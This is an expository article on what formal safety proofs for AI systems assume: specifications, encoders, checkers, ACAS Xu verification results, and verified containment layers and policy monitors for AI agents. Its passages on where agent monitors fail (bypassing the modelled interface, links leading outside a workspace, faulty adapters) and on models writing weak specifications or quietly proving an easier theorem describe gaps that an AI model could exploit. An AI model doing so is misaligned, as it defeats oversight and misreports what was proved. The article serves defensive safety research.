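# What sits in the trusted base of a formal AI safety guarantee

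## What a formal guarantee proves and what it takes on trust

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof, checked by a computer program, that a system has a stated safety property. Engineers already have such proofs for a few pieces of critical software, including seL4, the small core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler for the C language. Researchers now want them for artificial intelligence too, and some have begun to produce them for parts of AI systems. Proofs are attractive because one proof can cover every possible input, whereas tests only sample a system's behaviour. But a guarantee also has a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. For example, the stated property must be the right one, the mathematical description must fit the real machine, and the checking program must work.

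### Specification, model, proof and checker

A proof needs a precise statement to prove, called the specification. People ordinarily call a program correct if it has no bugs, but in formal methods "correct" means only that the code conforms to its specification, according to Computer Things' newsletter essay *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025). The essay gives the example of a function called inc, which should add one to a whole number. If the specification requires only that inc take a whole number and return a whole number, a version that subtracts one is provably correct. To rule that version out, someone has to add the property that inc(x) is greater than x.

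Because a specification is about mathematical objects and a running computer isn't one, engineers describe the system mathematically. This description, called the formal model, often consists of a set of possible states, a starting state and rules for which state may follow which. For an AI agent, a state might record which files are open, and a step from one state to the next might be a single request to read or delete a file.

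The proof itself is a list of steps, each so small that a program can check it by rule. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives one that fits in a paragraph. Take two statements x and y, each true or false, and four demands:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No choice of true and false meets all four demands, and the proof takes two steps. The first step uses demands 1 and 2 to show that x must be true. If x were false, y would have to be true to meet demand 1, and demand 2 would then fail. The second step uses that result and demands 3 and 4 to reach a contradiction. Since x is true, y must be true to meet demand 3, and demand 4 then fails. Each step lists the earlier lines it needs, in order, so whoever checks the proof doesn't have to search for anything.

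The program that accepts or rejects such a list is the proof checker. It must be sound, meaning that everything it accepts as true is true. Proof assistants such as Isabelle/HOL and Lean, in which people and AI systems write formal proofs, do the checking in a small core called the kernel. Finding a proof may take years of skilled work or a large and unreliable AI model, but nobody has to trust the person or model that found it, because a sound checker rejects bad proofs.

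### The conditional form of a guarantee

Few useful theorems about software have the form "P is always true". Most, as Computer Things points out, have the form "assuming Y, X is true". Binary search, a fast method of finding an item in a list, works only if the list is in order. A proof that the method is correct has that condition built in, and gives no assurance about a jumbled list. In general a guarantee looks like this:

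if A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ, then P.

The checker can confirm that P follows from the assumptions, but logic usually cannot determine whether those assumptions are true of a particular machine. Some of them are stated in the theorem. Others are left unstated, such as that the machine has enough memory, that no other process alters the program's data while it runs, and that the compiler and hardware work correctly. Any of these conditions can change long after the proof is finished. If an assumption is false, the proof no longer gives a reason to believe P, though P may still be true.

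*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a theorem about the layer of ordinary software through which an AI agent acts on the outside world. The proof treats the AI as a source of arbitrary actions, so it has to cover every action the interface permits, however clever or hostile the AI is. The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that an abstract model of the layer obeys the safety policy whatever sequence of actions arrives. The second, called refinement, is that every step of the concrete system matches a step the abstract model allows, and that the concrete step is safe if the abstract one is. Together, these assumptions imply, step by step from the starting state, that the concrete system always obeys the policy.

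For one small agent framework, PocketFlow, the verification tool Dafny proved both assumptions. To apply the result to the deployed program, Moon and Varshney also need every effect the agent has on the outside world to pass through the modelled interface, which they do not prove. If a bug in the operating system opened another route, the guarantee would no longer hold, even though the proof was still valid. Moon and Varshney also list as trusted the policy, the relations that link the abstract model to the concrete one, the Dafny verifier and compiler, and a small piece of code that hands over the AI's actions. The main attraction of the approach is that the AI model does not have to be trusted.

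*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction more generally. When Lean accepts a theorem, it validates a derivation in the encoded logic. Applying the theorem to a deployed system requires further assumptions, which the paper says should be written down.

### Trusted and trustworthy

The idea of a trusted base comes from American military computing. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, used the term for all of an operating system's access control mechanisms. The US Defense Department made it standard in August 1983, in evaluation criteria that became known as the Orange Book. The Orange Book defines the trusted computing base as every part of a system that helps to enforce its security policy or to keep protected code and data isolated. *Formal Verification of a Modern Boot Loader* (Constable, Sutton and colleagues,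 2018) quotes this definition and applies it to an ordinary web server, where the trusted base consists of the hardware, firmware, boot loader, operating system and web server software, which can easily come to millions of lines of code.

Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* adopts the US National Security Agency (NSA) definition, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In his example, an NSA employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy. Similarly, a part of a system belongs to the trusted base if the guarantee depends on it, but it is trustworthy only if there is good reason to think it works.

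Constable and colleagues describe two ways to improve the trusted base. One is to shrink it, so that less has to be right. The other is to make what remains more trustworthy, for instance by writing it in a safer programming language or proving it correct. Official evaluation has a weaker record, at least according to *Trusted vs trustworthy computer systems* (2008), a blog post from a company that sold small operating-system cores. The post put the cost of the highest grade under the Common Criteria, the Orange Book's successor, at about $10,000 per line of code, and argued that the buyer got no security guarantee for the money. The company was selling a rival product, so it was not a neutral source.

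The trusted base of a formal guarantee includes the specification and the assumptions as well as the machinery. Philipp's project is a good current example of how to report this base. AI agents write all of its code and proofs, and the system accepts an automated solver's answer only if the evidence for it passes a verified checker. Each result comes with a "trust manifest" that lists what a user must still take on trust. For the project as a whole, that includes the Isabelle kernel, several compilers and translators, the parsers that read the input, the code that prints the verdict, and the human review of the specifications. The project does not cover attacks on the hardware, the operating system or the build machine. After a specification has been reviewed, the environment blocks the implementing agents from changing it. Philipp acknowledges that this prevents tampering but that people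 may still have approved a wrong specification.

*PerMIT* (2026), a paper on the stored memory of AI agents, contains a similar disclosure. Lean checked the theorems about a single user's interpreter, but several extensions, such as the treatment of batched runs, are proved only on paper. The main theorems use two named axioms, which are statements assumed without proof, and no placeholders for missing proofs. Readers can therefore tell which parts a machine has checked and which a person still needs to check carefully.

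### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines and defends guaranteed safe AI, an ambitious family of approaches to proving properties of AI systems. These approaches have three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or some other quantitative assurance, that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

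The guarantee holds only "relative to the world model". Without a world model, a proof can relate only inputs to outputs, for example by showing that a car's controller never commands a turn sharper than some angle. Proving that the car never hits a pedestrian requires a mathematical account of roads, brakes and people. In Dalrymple and colleagues' driving example, the specification is a ranked set of driving rules, and the world model covers the car's other parts, other road users, the weather and human behaviour. Some of the model comes from data rather than experts. Because the model may not fit a given road, the car should also carry monitors that check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold.

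"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by how much safety it would give if it worked. The grades for world models start with no model and rise through opaque learned simulators and models that experts have fully audited to models proven to be sound abstractions of physical law. The top grade also has no world model, because its specification covers every possible world. Specifications range from none to a complete account of everything humans might want. Verifiers range from informal testing to proof, and a strong guarantee can allow some risk if it gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

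The verifier requires the least trust of the three. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, so people need to understand only the checker, not the proof. No comparably small program can check that a world model resembles the world, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can build good enough models for open-ended AI.

### Which claims about AI rest on proof

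Most evidence about the safety of AI systems comes from tests, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and training methods that usually work. Claims that rest on proof are narrower and differ in what they are about.

Some guarantees concern the network itself. A trained neural network is a mathematical function, so one can prove theorems about it, for example that no sufficiently small change to a given image alters the label. For language models, Moon and Varshney point to BEAVER, a 2025 method that computes sound bounds on how often a model's output meets constraints such as a correct format or the absence of leaked personal data. A formal rule must be able to recognise violations of the constraint in the text. This is a severe limit, because such a rule could detect a telephone number but not whether the text is misleading.

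Other guarantees, such as the containment proof, concern the software around the model. Because the proof is independent of the model, what it can guarantee is limited. Containment can stop an agent from deleting a database or sending data to an unapproved address, provided the policy forbids the action and its effect passes through the interface. It cannot stop the agent from lying, and Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from the proof's scope.

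A proof can also concern a single action or output. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that translates each action an agent proposes into logic, then uses a solver to look for contradictions with the current state or with fixed safety rules. The safety proof uses induction on the number of actions: if the system is safe after k actions, and the check admits only a safe next action, it is safe after k + 1. The guarantee depends on an assumption called "Structured Intent Fidelity", that the real action does what its logical version describes and has no side effects outside the model, which is a lot to assume about a command on a real computer.

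When an AI's output is a proof or a verified program, a checker can judge it directly. Even then, *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) cautions that acceptance by Lean shows correctness only relative to the formal statement and its dependencies. It does not show that the AI kept the statement its user had in mind. Lean would also accept the proof if the agent had switched to an easier theorem without telling the user, so the paper's system adds an audit of the axioms and a fresh reviewer for each candidate.

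### How small doubts add up

A proof supports a guarantee only if its assumptions hold, so small doubts about each assumption can add up. Suppose a guarantee rests on eight assumptions, each with at most a 1% chance of failing, and the proof is certainly correct. The chance that at least one assumption fails could be as high as 8%, which happens if each has exactly a 1% chance of failing and no two ever fail together. At 1% each, the chance is about 7.7% (1 − 0.99⁸) if failures are independent and only 1% if all eight always fail together. A more rigorous proof would not lower these figures, because they already assume the proof is correct.

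The arithmetic is an instance of a general theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* explains, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. It can equal that sum if the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them. So the chance that the guaranteed property is false is also at most 8%. A guarantee with few assumptions, each well supported, therefore deserves confidence.

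A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took a seven-component fragment of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and calculated that one must be 99.3% sure of each component to be 95% sure of the whole fragment. They expected that to be very hard to achieve, and they found it difficult to put credible numbers on confidence at all. However, their fragment needed every claim to hold, and using several different arguments for the same claim might give more confidence.

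A guarantee can weaken as it covers more steps, just as it can when it rests on more assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε were 0.1%, for example, this lower bound would be about 90% after a hundred steps and about 37% after a thousand.

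### The parts of the trusted base

From the specification down to the hardware, the trusted base of a formal guarantee about an AI system consists of:

1. the specification, the formal statement of the property;
2. the encoder, whatever turns real behaviour, inputs or language into the formal objects of the theorem, such as a parser or a sensor pipeline;
3. the model of the environment, including what an attacker can do;
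4. the proof checker, with its kernel and the axioms it admits;
5. the unverified code around the verified core;
6. the compilers and translators that turn verified text into a running program;
7. the deployed weights of the neural network and the arithmetic that computes with them;
8. the lowest layer of software and the hardware under it.

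## The specification: proving the wrong property or too little

A proof can show only that a program satisfies a formal specification, but what people want from the program starts as an informal idea. If someone doubts that the specification captures that idea, writing a more careful one and proving that the two agree doesn't help, because the same doubt applies to the second. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu et al., 2024) dates this observation to 1985 and concludes that matching a specification to its author's intent can only be a best effort.

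When a specification requires too little, a faulty program can satisfy it, and once the proof succeeds nobody has a reason to look again. Requiring too much wastes time, because the proof fails and someone has to find out why, but it does not put a faulty program into use.

### Four faults

The simplest fault is a missing property. Goldweber and colleagues give the example of a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. A natural first specification is that the output must be in order:

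for all i < j, out[i] ≤ out[j]

Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and so does one that always returns 1, 42, 100. The specification also needs to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

A specification can also contain the wrong property. The function leftpad adds characters to the left of a text until the text reaches a given width. Several people have proved versions of it correct, and the property they proved, as Computer Things explains, is about length:

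length(leftpad(c, n, s)) = max(n, length(s))

People who use leftpad usually want text to line up on a screen. Character count matches visible width for plain English text, but a Hebrew letter with vowel and accent marks can count as several characters while taking up the space of one. A verified leftpad then adds too little padding. The newsletter points out that the stronger property, visual alignment, would be hard to prove and perhaps even to express, because it depends on the font and on what people perceive.

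A vacuous property is true only because its conditions never arise:

for all payments p, if amount(p) < 0 and amount(p) > 100, then approved(p) = false

No amount is both below 0 and above 100, so every payment program satisfies this line. Real cases are harder to spot. In January 2022 the company Notional Finance found that a verified smart contract, a program that handles money on a blockchain, would let someone spend the same funds twice. According to Goldweber and colleagues, part of the specification was vacuous, so the proof succeeded despite the bug.

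Finally, a specification may merely restate the implementation. Suppose a program computes a fee with the single line "return x / 10", and its specification is:

fee(x) = x / 10

If the fee was supposed to be one per cent but the code and the specification both use a different figure, the proof still succeeds. This is a particular danger when a person or an AI writes the specification by reading the code.

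### What Katz and colleagues proved about ACAS Xu

The proofs about ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, were correct but proved too little. Once a second, the system takes in the positions, headings and speeds of its own aircraft and an intruder. It then advises a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

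The designers had stored this advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. It scores each of the five possible pieces of advice, and the lowest score is best.

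Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a solver that could prove statements about such a network for every input in a region. They tried it on ten properties:

| Property | Situation | Required output | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score of "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Held on 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst advice | 36 | Failed on 35, held on 1 |
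| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching | "Clear of conflict" is not the best advice | 42 | Held on all |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly | "Clear of conflict" is not the best advice | 42 | Held on all |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Held |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
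| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Failed |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advice weak right | Strong left | 1 | Held |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |

The failure of property 8 exposed a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. With property 2, the property itself was at fault, since Katz and colleagues report that its failures turned out to be acceptable behaviour. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after one turn they may advise another even if the intruder is far away.

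Property 2 has nevertheless stayed in use as a benchmark. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) treats violations of it as unsafe inputs and calculates that they make up at least 2.35% of the region for one network. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) reverses the property, calling a network unsafe if its best advice is "clear of conflict", even though that would be the sensible advice for a slow and distant intruder.

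Property 3 held on every network, but it gives less assurance than its description suggests. It applies when the aircraft are between 1,500 and 1,800 feet apart and flying almost straight at each other, each at 960 feet per second or more. They would meet in less than a second, too soon for a strong turn to move an aircraft more than about 20 feet sideways. The property also requires only that the network advise some turn, so a turn towards the intruder would satisfy it.

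### What Bak and Tran found in the whole control loop

All ten properties have the same form:

for every input x in region R, the scores N(x) meet condition C

Here N is a single network, evaluated once. Katz and colleagues did not claim that these results prove collision avoidance, which they left to future work.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, took up the question. They described a flight as a series of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, one for each second. Each state follows from the one before by sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, N(sₜ)), where f describes how the aircraft move and N now stands for whichever of the 45 networks applies. The property they tried to prove was:

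for every flight that starts with the aircraft out of range, no sₜ is a near mid-air collision

A near mid-air collision meant that the aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

The first kind of theorem does not imply the second because it leaves out f, the motion of the aircraft, and the later advice, which may undo the effect of the first turn. Most of the ten properties also cover only small regions, whereas advice given anywhere in the operating range may lead to a collision. So the networks could satisfy all ten properties and still give advice that leads to a collision.

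Bak and Tran simplified real flight. The intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft followed all advice exactly and at once. They started from every possible collision and worked backwards, second by second, to see whether any could have begun with the aircraft out of range. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. The rounding slightly changed the system, so when they found a collision, they replayed it on the original networks.

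Collisions appeared within a minute, and they occurred in the original system too. In one encounter, the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but their own aircraft was too slow to get clear. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back into that path. In a third, the advice switched from weak left to strong right just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, and the aircraft collided a few seconds later. Although those angles represent the same direction, Bak and Tran suspect that the numerical jump caused the collision.

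They did prove the rounded system safe for a narrower range of conditions. When its own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the system was safe in all 3.7 million cases they had to check. The proof does not apply to the original networks. When they lowered the speed range to 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and they found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

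Random testing would have found few of these encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated flights. On average, a batch contained about 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout, and 0.07 when their altitudes differed at first.

This doesn't mean the networks made flying more dangerous overall. Designers often judge collision avoidance by comparing the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulations. A system can do well on that measure and still cause a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

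### Later work on collision avoidance

ACAS Xu's networks were an early prototype, and researchers have since proved more about similar systems. Before Bak and Tran's work, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, verified the whole control loop for two simplified open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They then relaxed the limits on the aircraft's motion until the proof failed, and so found a safe range of accelerations and turn rates.

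In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) set out a series of increasingly hard problems and judged the full problem beyond the tools of the time. They also noted that no proof is possible against a faster intruder that keeps turning towards its target. Any useful specification therefore needs an assumption about how the intruder behaves.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) showed in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that a theorem about a single network's inputs and outputs can imply collision avoidance, provided its specification comes from a proof about the aircraft's motion. They started with rules for climbing and descending that other researchers had already proved safe, in a proof that accounted for that motion. From those rules they derived the condition that a network's advice must meet at each moment. If a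 network meets the condition throughout the safe starting region, the existing proof also covers the network, for flights of any length.

Teuber and colleagues applied this method to eight networks of the vertical system, with intruders in level flight. They proved two networks safe and found the other six unsafe. In one unsafe encounter, a network reversed its earlier advice to climb, and a near collision followed six seconds later. The two proofs do not cover "clear of conflict" advice. A partial search also found counterexamples for these two networks when the intruder was climbing or descending.

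*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) combines neural networks with a small table that corrects every known error. The combined system matches the original advice table at every point on a grid of inputs. For the simplified horizontal system, the networks match the original table at 99.65% of the points on average, and the small table supplies the rest. The specification is the original table, so an error in that table would pass into the new system. This is a real danger, since earlier research had shown the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe, according to Teuber and colleagues.

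The 2017 properties are still useful for comparing verification tools. They supplied 186 test problems in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). Solving all 186 shows that a tool can analyze neural networks, but not that aircraft using those networks will stay apart.

### Checks on a specification

People usually check a specification by reading it, which is practical because specifications tend to be much shorter than the programs and proofs that go with them. But readers can easily overlook a missing property, and manual inspection had missed the fault in the Notional contract. Experts make such mistakes too. Goldweber and colleagues cite an earlier study of three verified distributed systems, all built by specialists, in which two of the 16 bugs were in specifications.

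People can also test a specification by trying to prove consequences that should follow from it. Given the input 1, 6, 7, 2, a correct sorting specification should imply that the output is 1, 2, 6, 7. With the faulty specification above, this proof fails, and one can confirm the fault by proving that the specification accepts an empty list as the output. Goldweber and colleagues call these spec-testing proofs. They don't require a finished program, but a failed proof is ambiguous because the prover may only need more hints. They also cover only the cases that someone thinks to try.

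*IronSpec* also includes an automatic check that warns when a specification leaves the output wholly or partly unconstrained by the input. The check can catch a missing link between the two, as in the sorting example, but it doesn't test whether the specification fits the program's purpose, so a fee of ten per cent instead of one per cent would pass.

Vacuity checks test whether a proof succeeds too easily. Moon and Varshney, who verified the PocketFlow agent framework, remove nearly all the content from the main condition that their proof maintains at each step, and empty the supporting proofs. If the verifier still accepts the proof, they reject the specification. Because the check tests the proof as a whole, it can miss one empty condition among meaningful ones, as it did in their study.

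Mutation testing traditionally introduces small errors into a program or its model to see which ones the specification fails to detect. Cordy, Lazreg and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Strengthening Formal Specifications with Mutation Model Checking*, tried this on two case studies, whose specifications detected only 40% and 60% of the random changes. Some of the changes may have been harmless, so these figures are not error rates, but they suggest that the specifications left much of the models' behaviour unconstrained. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, apply mutation testing to Dafny specifications, which they consider as prone to error as the programs.

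Goldweber and colleagues change the specification instead of the program. Suppose a specification requires a result of at least 0. Their tool might strengthen this to "greater than 0" and rerun the existing proof. If the proof still passes, the program meets a stronger requirement than the original specification set, and a developer has to decide whether the specification should include that requirement. Often it shouldn't, because a good specification may deliberately allow different programs.

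More seriously, this kind of mutation testing can miss an error that the program and the specification share. A specification that merely restates the code is exactly as strong as the program, so every stronger version fails verification and no warning appears.

Even with these limits, when Goldweber and colleagues ran the checks on 14 specifications, they found ten bugs in the six that came from real verified systems, with at least one in each. Those systems included an Amazon encryption library and a SAT solver, which decides whether a set of logical constraints can all be satisfied.

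### Specifications written by language models

AI systems now write specifications as well as programs and proofs. This creates an incentive to write weak specifications, because they are easier to prove. An AI that can see the program may also copy the program's behaviour, including its mistakes, into the specification.

To prevent such copying, Moon and Varshney have a language model write the safety property without access to the program. They ran their system four times on two agent programs, hiding the code from the model in only some of the runs. Every specification passed their checks, and the verifier accepted every final proof. When the model could see the code, it copied a few details, such as references to particular lines, but no specification merely restated the program. Four runs are far too few to estimate an error rate.

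Measuring error rates on a larger scale requires a way to recognise a bad specification. One way is to test the specification on answers already known to be correct or wrong. If it rejects a correct answer, it is wrong or too strong, and if it accepts a wrong answer, it is too weak. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM driven User Intent Formalization*, points out that these tests cannot always be done by running code, because specifications in languages built for verification can contain phrases such as "for every whole number", and no computer can try every whole number. Lahiri proposes testing such specifications symbolically, by reasoning logically about them.

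Another approach is to test a specification on many generated inputs, as programmers have done with ordinary code for 25 years. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, reports that this works surprisingly well on specifications that language models write in Lean. It also flagged about 10% of the published, human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as too weak.

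That figure is about people's mistakes, but it also matters for measuring models. If a benchmark uses one of these weak specifications as its answer key, a model that reproduces the fault gets full marks, while one that adds the missing property might lose marks. Random inputs can miss a fault that appears only in rare cases, so the true share of weak specifications could be higher than 10%.

### Honesty, harm and what can be stated formally

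The properties people most want from AI have no accepted formal statement. Proving that an assistant never deceives its user would require a mathematical account of what the assistant takes to be true and what the user will come to believe. A proof that it avoids harm would need a definition of harm that covers situations nobody has foreseen, a task some critics regard as hopeless.

Researchers often prove a narrower property related to the one they care about. The 2024 verification competition included problems based on two real concerns, whether chatbots disclose that they are machines and whether medical chatbots give harmful advice. The networks in these problems classify sentences, which they receive as lists of numbers. The property to prove is that a network labels every point in a given box of such lists "positive". A proof of this shows that the classifier is consistent within the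 box, but it doesn't establish what the chatbot then tells its user.

Robustness is another narrow property, with a definition that fits on one line. A network is robust at an input x, for changes up to size δ, if:

for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, the network gives x and x′ the same label

A network is locally robust at an input if its label stays the same whenever no single number in the input changes by more than δ. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary inputs and found it robust at three of them for every δ they tried, up to 0.1. But the definition does not require the label to be correct, so a network can satisfy it while giving the wrong label.

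Limits on an agent's actions are easier to state. In the PocketFlow proof, the agent may read only files inside its workspace, may use only tools on an approved list, and must stop after a set number of steps. A program can check each limit from the requested action and the current state, without interpreting what the agent means. Moon and Varshney note that such a guarantee is stronger when the software offers fewer kinds of action. If one permitted action is to run any command on the computer, the agent can do almost anything, so the proof provides little protection.

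## The encoder: turning behaviour into formal objects

The limits Moon and Varshney proved for PocketFlow concern paths, tools and step counts. But a language model produces text, and people care about which files the computer opens. The encoder is whatever connects these by turning real behaviour, inputs or language into the formal objects of a theorem.

Write α(w) for the formal object that an encoder assigns to a real event w. A proof can establish that α(w) has some formal property P, but people want w itself to have a real property Q. Getting from one to the other requires a further statement:

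for every real event w, if P(α(w)) then Q(w)

A proof checker cannot confirm that the encoder has represented an event correctly, because events in the world are not mathematical objects. If the encoding is wrong, the proof is still valid, but it is about something other than what happened. For example, if a customer types 3/4 to mean 4 March and the encoder reads it as 3 April, a verified booking program will book the wrong date while still meeting its specification.

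The statement is a one-way implication, so an encoder doesn't have to be exact. It may treat some harmless events as dangerous, which makes the system less useful, as long as it never makes a dangerous event look harmless.

AI systems use three main kinds of encoder. Parsers turn a model's output into structured actions, perception systems turn sensor data into a description of the surroundings, and translators turn natural language into logic.

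### One file read in PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney state exactly where the formal part of their system begins and ends. In Dafny, they represent the AI as a procedure with no body that returns a value of type `Action`. Because the procedure has no body, the verifier has to allow for every value of that type.

Each step of the program starts in a state t, receives an action a, emits an event f and ends in a state t′. An event is the formal counterpart of an effect on the outside world, such as reading a particular file, and a refused action produces an event with no effect. The policy Π₂(t, a, f, t′) is true if the step is acceptable. The abstract model has its own states s, events e and policy Π₁. With s ~ t meaning that an abstract state matches a concrete one, the theorem's two assumptions, abstract safety and refinement, come to four conditions:

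1. Every step of the abstract model satisfies Π₁, whatever actions arrive.
2. The two starting states match: s₀ ~ t₀.
3. If s ~ t and action a takes the program from t to t′ with event f, then a can take the model from s to some s′ with a matching event e, and s′ ~ t′.
4. For any such pair of steps, Π₁(s, a, e, s′) implies Π₂(t, a, f, t′).

The conclusion is that for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, and for every step i:

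Π₂(tᵢ, aᵢ, fᵢ, tᵢ₊₁)

In words, every event the program emits obeys the policy, whatever the AI does. The proof copies a run of the program into the abstract model, action by action. Every step of the copy is safe by condition 1, and condition 4 then implies that every step of the program is safe too.

For file reads, the policy requires the path to start with the path of the agent's workspace. If the AI asks to read a file of notes there, the request goes through these stages:

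| Stage | What happens | Proved or trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Model text | The AI writes a request to read the file | Neither, since the text may be anything |
| Parser | Ordinary code turns the text into an action | Trusted to produce a value of type Action |
| Hand-over | A small piece of code passes the action to the verified program | Trusted to pass on a value of type Action |
| Decision | The program compares the path with the workspace and accepts or refuses | Proved in Dafny; the compiled Python version is trusted |
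| Boundary event | The program emits an event for the read | Proved to obey the policy |
| Real effect | Python and the operating system open a file | Trusted to match the event |

Besides the trusted stages in the table, Moon and Varshney's trusted base includes the policy, the relations between the abstract and concrete models, and the Dafny verifier.

This guarantee does not depend on the parser interpreting requests correctly. If the parser misinterprets a request, it produces a different action, and the program checks that action too. The error can therefore make the agent open the wrong file inside the workspace, but it cannot make the program emit a forbidden event.

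The last stage matters much more, because the guarantee holds only if every effect passes through the modelled interface. Moon and Varshney call this assumption "effect exclusivity". A direct call to Python's own file functions would break it, as would network access by another route. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend also running the agent in a sandbox, although sandboxes have faults too.

An effect that does pass through the interface must also match its event. The theorem compares only the text at the beginning of a path. On most computers a folder can contain links to files stored elsewhere, so a path that starts in the workspace can lead to a file outside it. The theorem doesn't cover how the operating system follows a path.

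Moon and Varshney also tested the compiled Python program with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This is some evidence that the compiler preserved the program's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the program's real effects, because the record would not include an effect that bypassed the interface.

### A safety condition about an empty list

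An encoder can also fail by having no formal object for the behaviour that matters. This happened when Moon and Varshney used language models to write specifications and proofs for two workflows, one that read files and one that looked up documents to answer questions. They made four runs to compare specifications written with and without access to the program's code.

Every specification passed three checks, or "gates". The first confirmed that the Dafny text was well formed. Of the other two, one emptied the proof and one added a plausible error to it, and both confirmed that Dafny rejected the result. Dafny then accepted every final proof.

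The document workflow keeps a list of the documents it has read, docs_read, and may read only those on an approved list, allowed_docs. But the template for the safety condition had no fields for documents. Its nearest equivalents were for tools:

for every entry t in tool_calls, t is in allowed_tools

When the language model could not see the code, it treated each document as a tool call. The condition then meant that the agent read only approved documents, which was the right property despite the odd name. When the model could see the code, it identified that docs_read had no counterpart in the template and left tool_calls empty in every state. Dafny proved the condition because an empty list satisfies it, but the proof did not restrict which documents the agent read.

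The formula was the same in both cases, so reading it would not have revealed the fault. The gates missed the fault because they damaged other parts of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety condition applies to something the system can do. Curiously, the model with more information produced the emptier specification, but one workflow is not enough to tell whether this is common.

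### Rules that depend on outside facts

PocketFlow needs little more than the action to decide on a file read. In customer service, a rule may depend on who owns an order or whether the customer has agreed to a charge, so the encoder has to supply those facts as well as the actions.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a monitor that checks each request by an agent against a policy written in Lean. A program called an adapter looks up the relevant facts and passes them to a decision procedure:

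decision = D(a, O(s, a), H)

Here a is the request, s is the real state of the company's records, O is the adapter and H is the history so far. Sankar and colleagues proved that, given the facts D receives, it allows a request only if the policy does. If the adapter reports the wrong owner for an order, D will apply the policy correctly, but to the wrong owner. The guarantee therefore assumes that the adapter reports the records faithfully and, as with PocketFlow, that every consequential request passes through the monitor.

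The adapter takes its facts from the company's records, never from the agent's text, so an agent can't get a refund approved by writing that the customer has agreed to it. If a fact is missing or malformed, the monitor refuses the request.

Sankar and colleagues tested five language models on a customer-service benchmark. Without the monitor, the agents carried out at least 33 actions that the Lean policy forbids, and with it they carried out none. An AI judge also compared the agents' actions with the benchmark's original policy, which is written in English. It flagged violations in 9.7% of the conversations without the monitor and 5.6% with it, though these figures are approximate because the judge makes mistakes. Some violations were to be expected even with the monitor, because Sankar and colleagues had formalised only the rules that a check on tool use can enforce.

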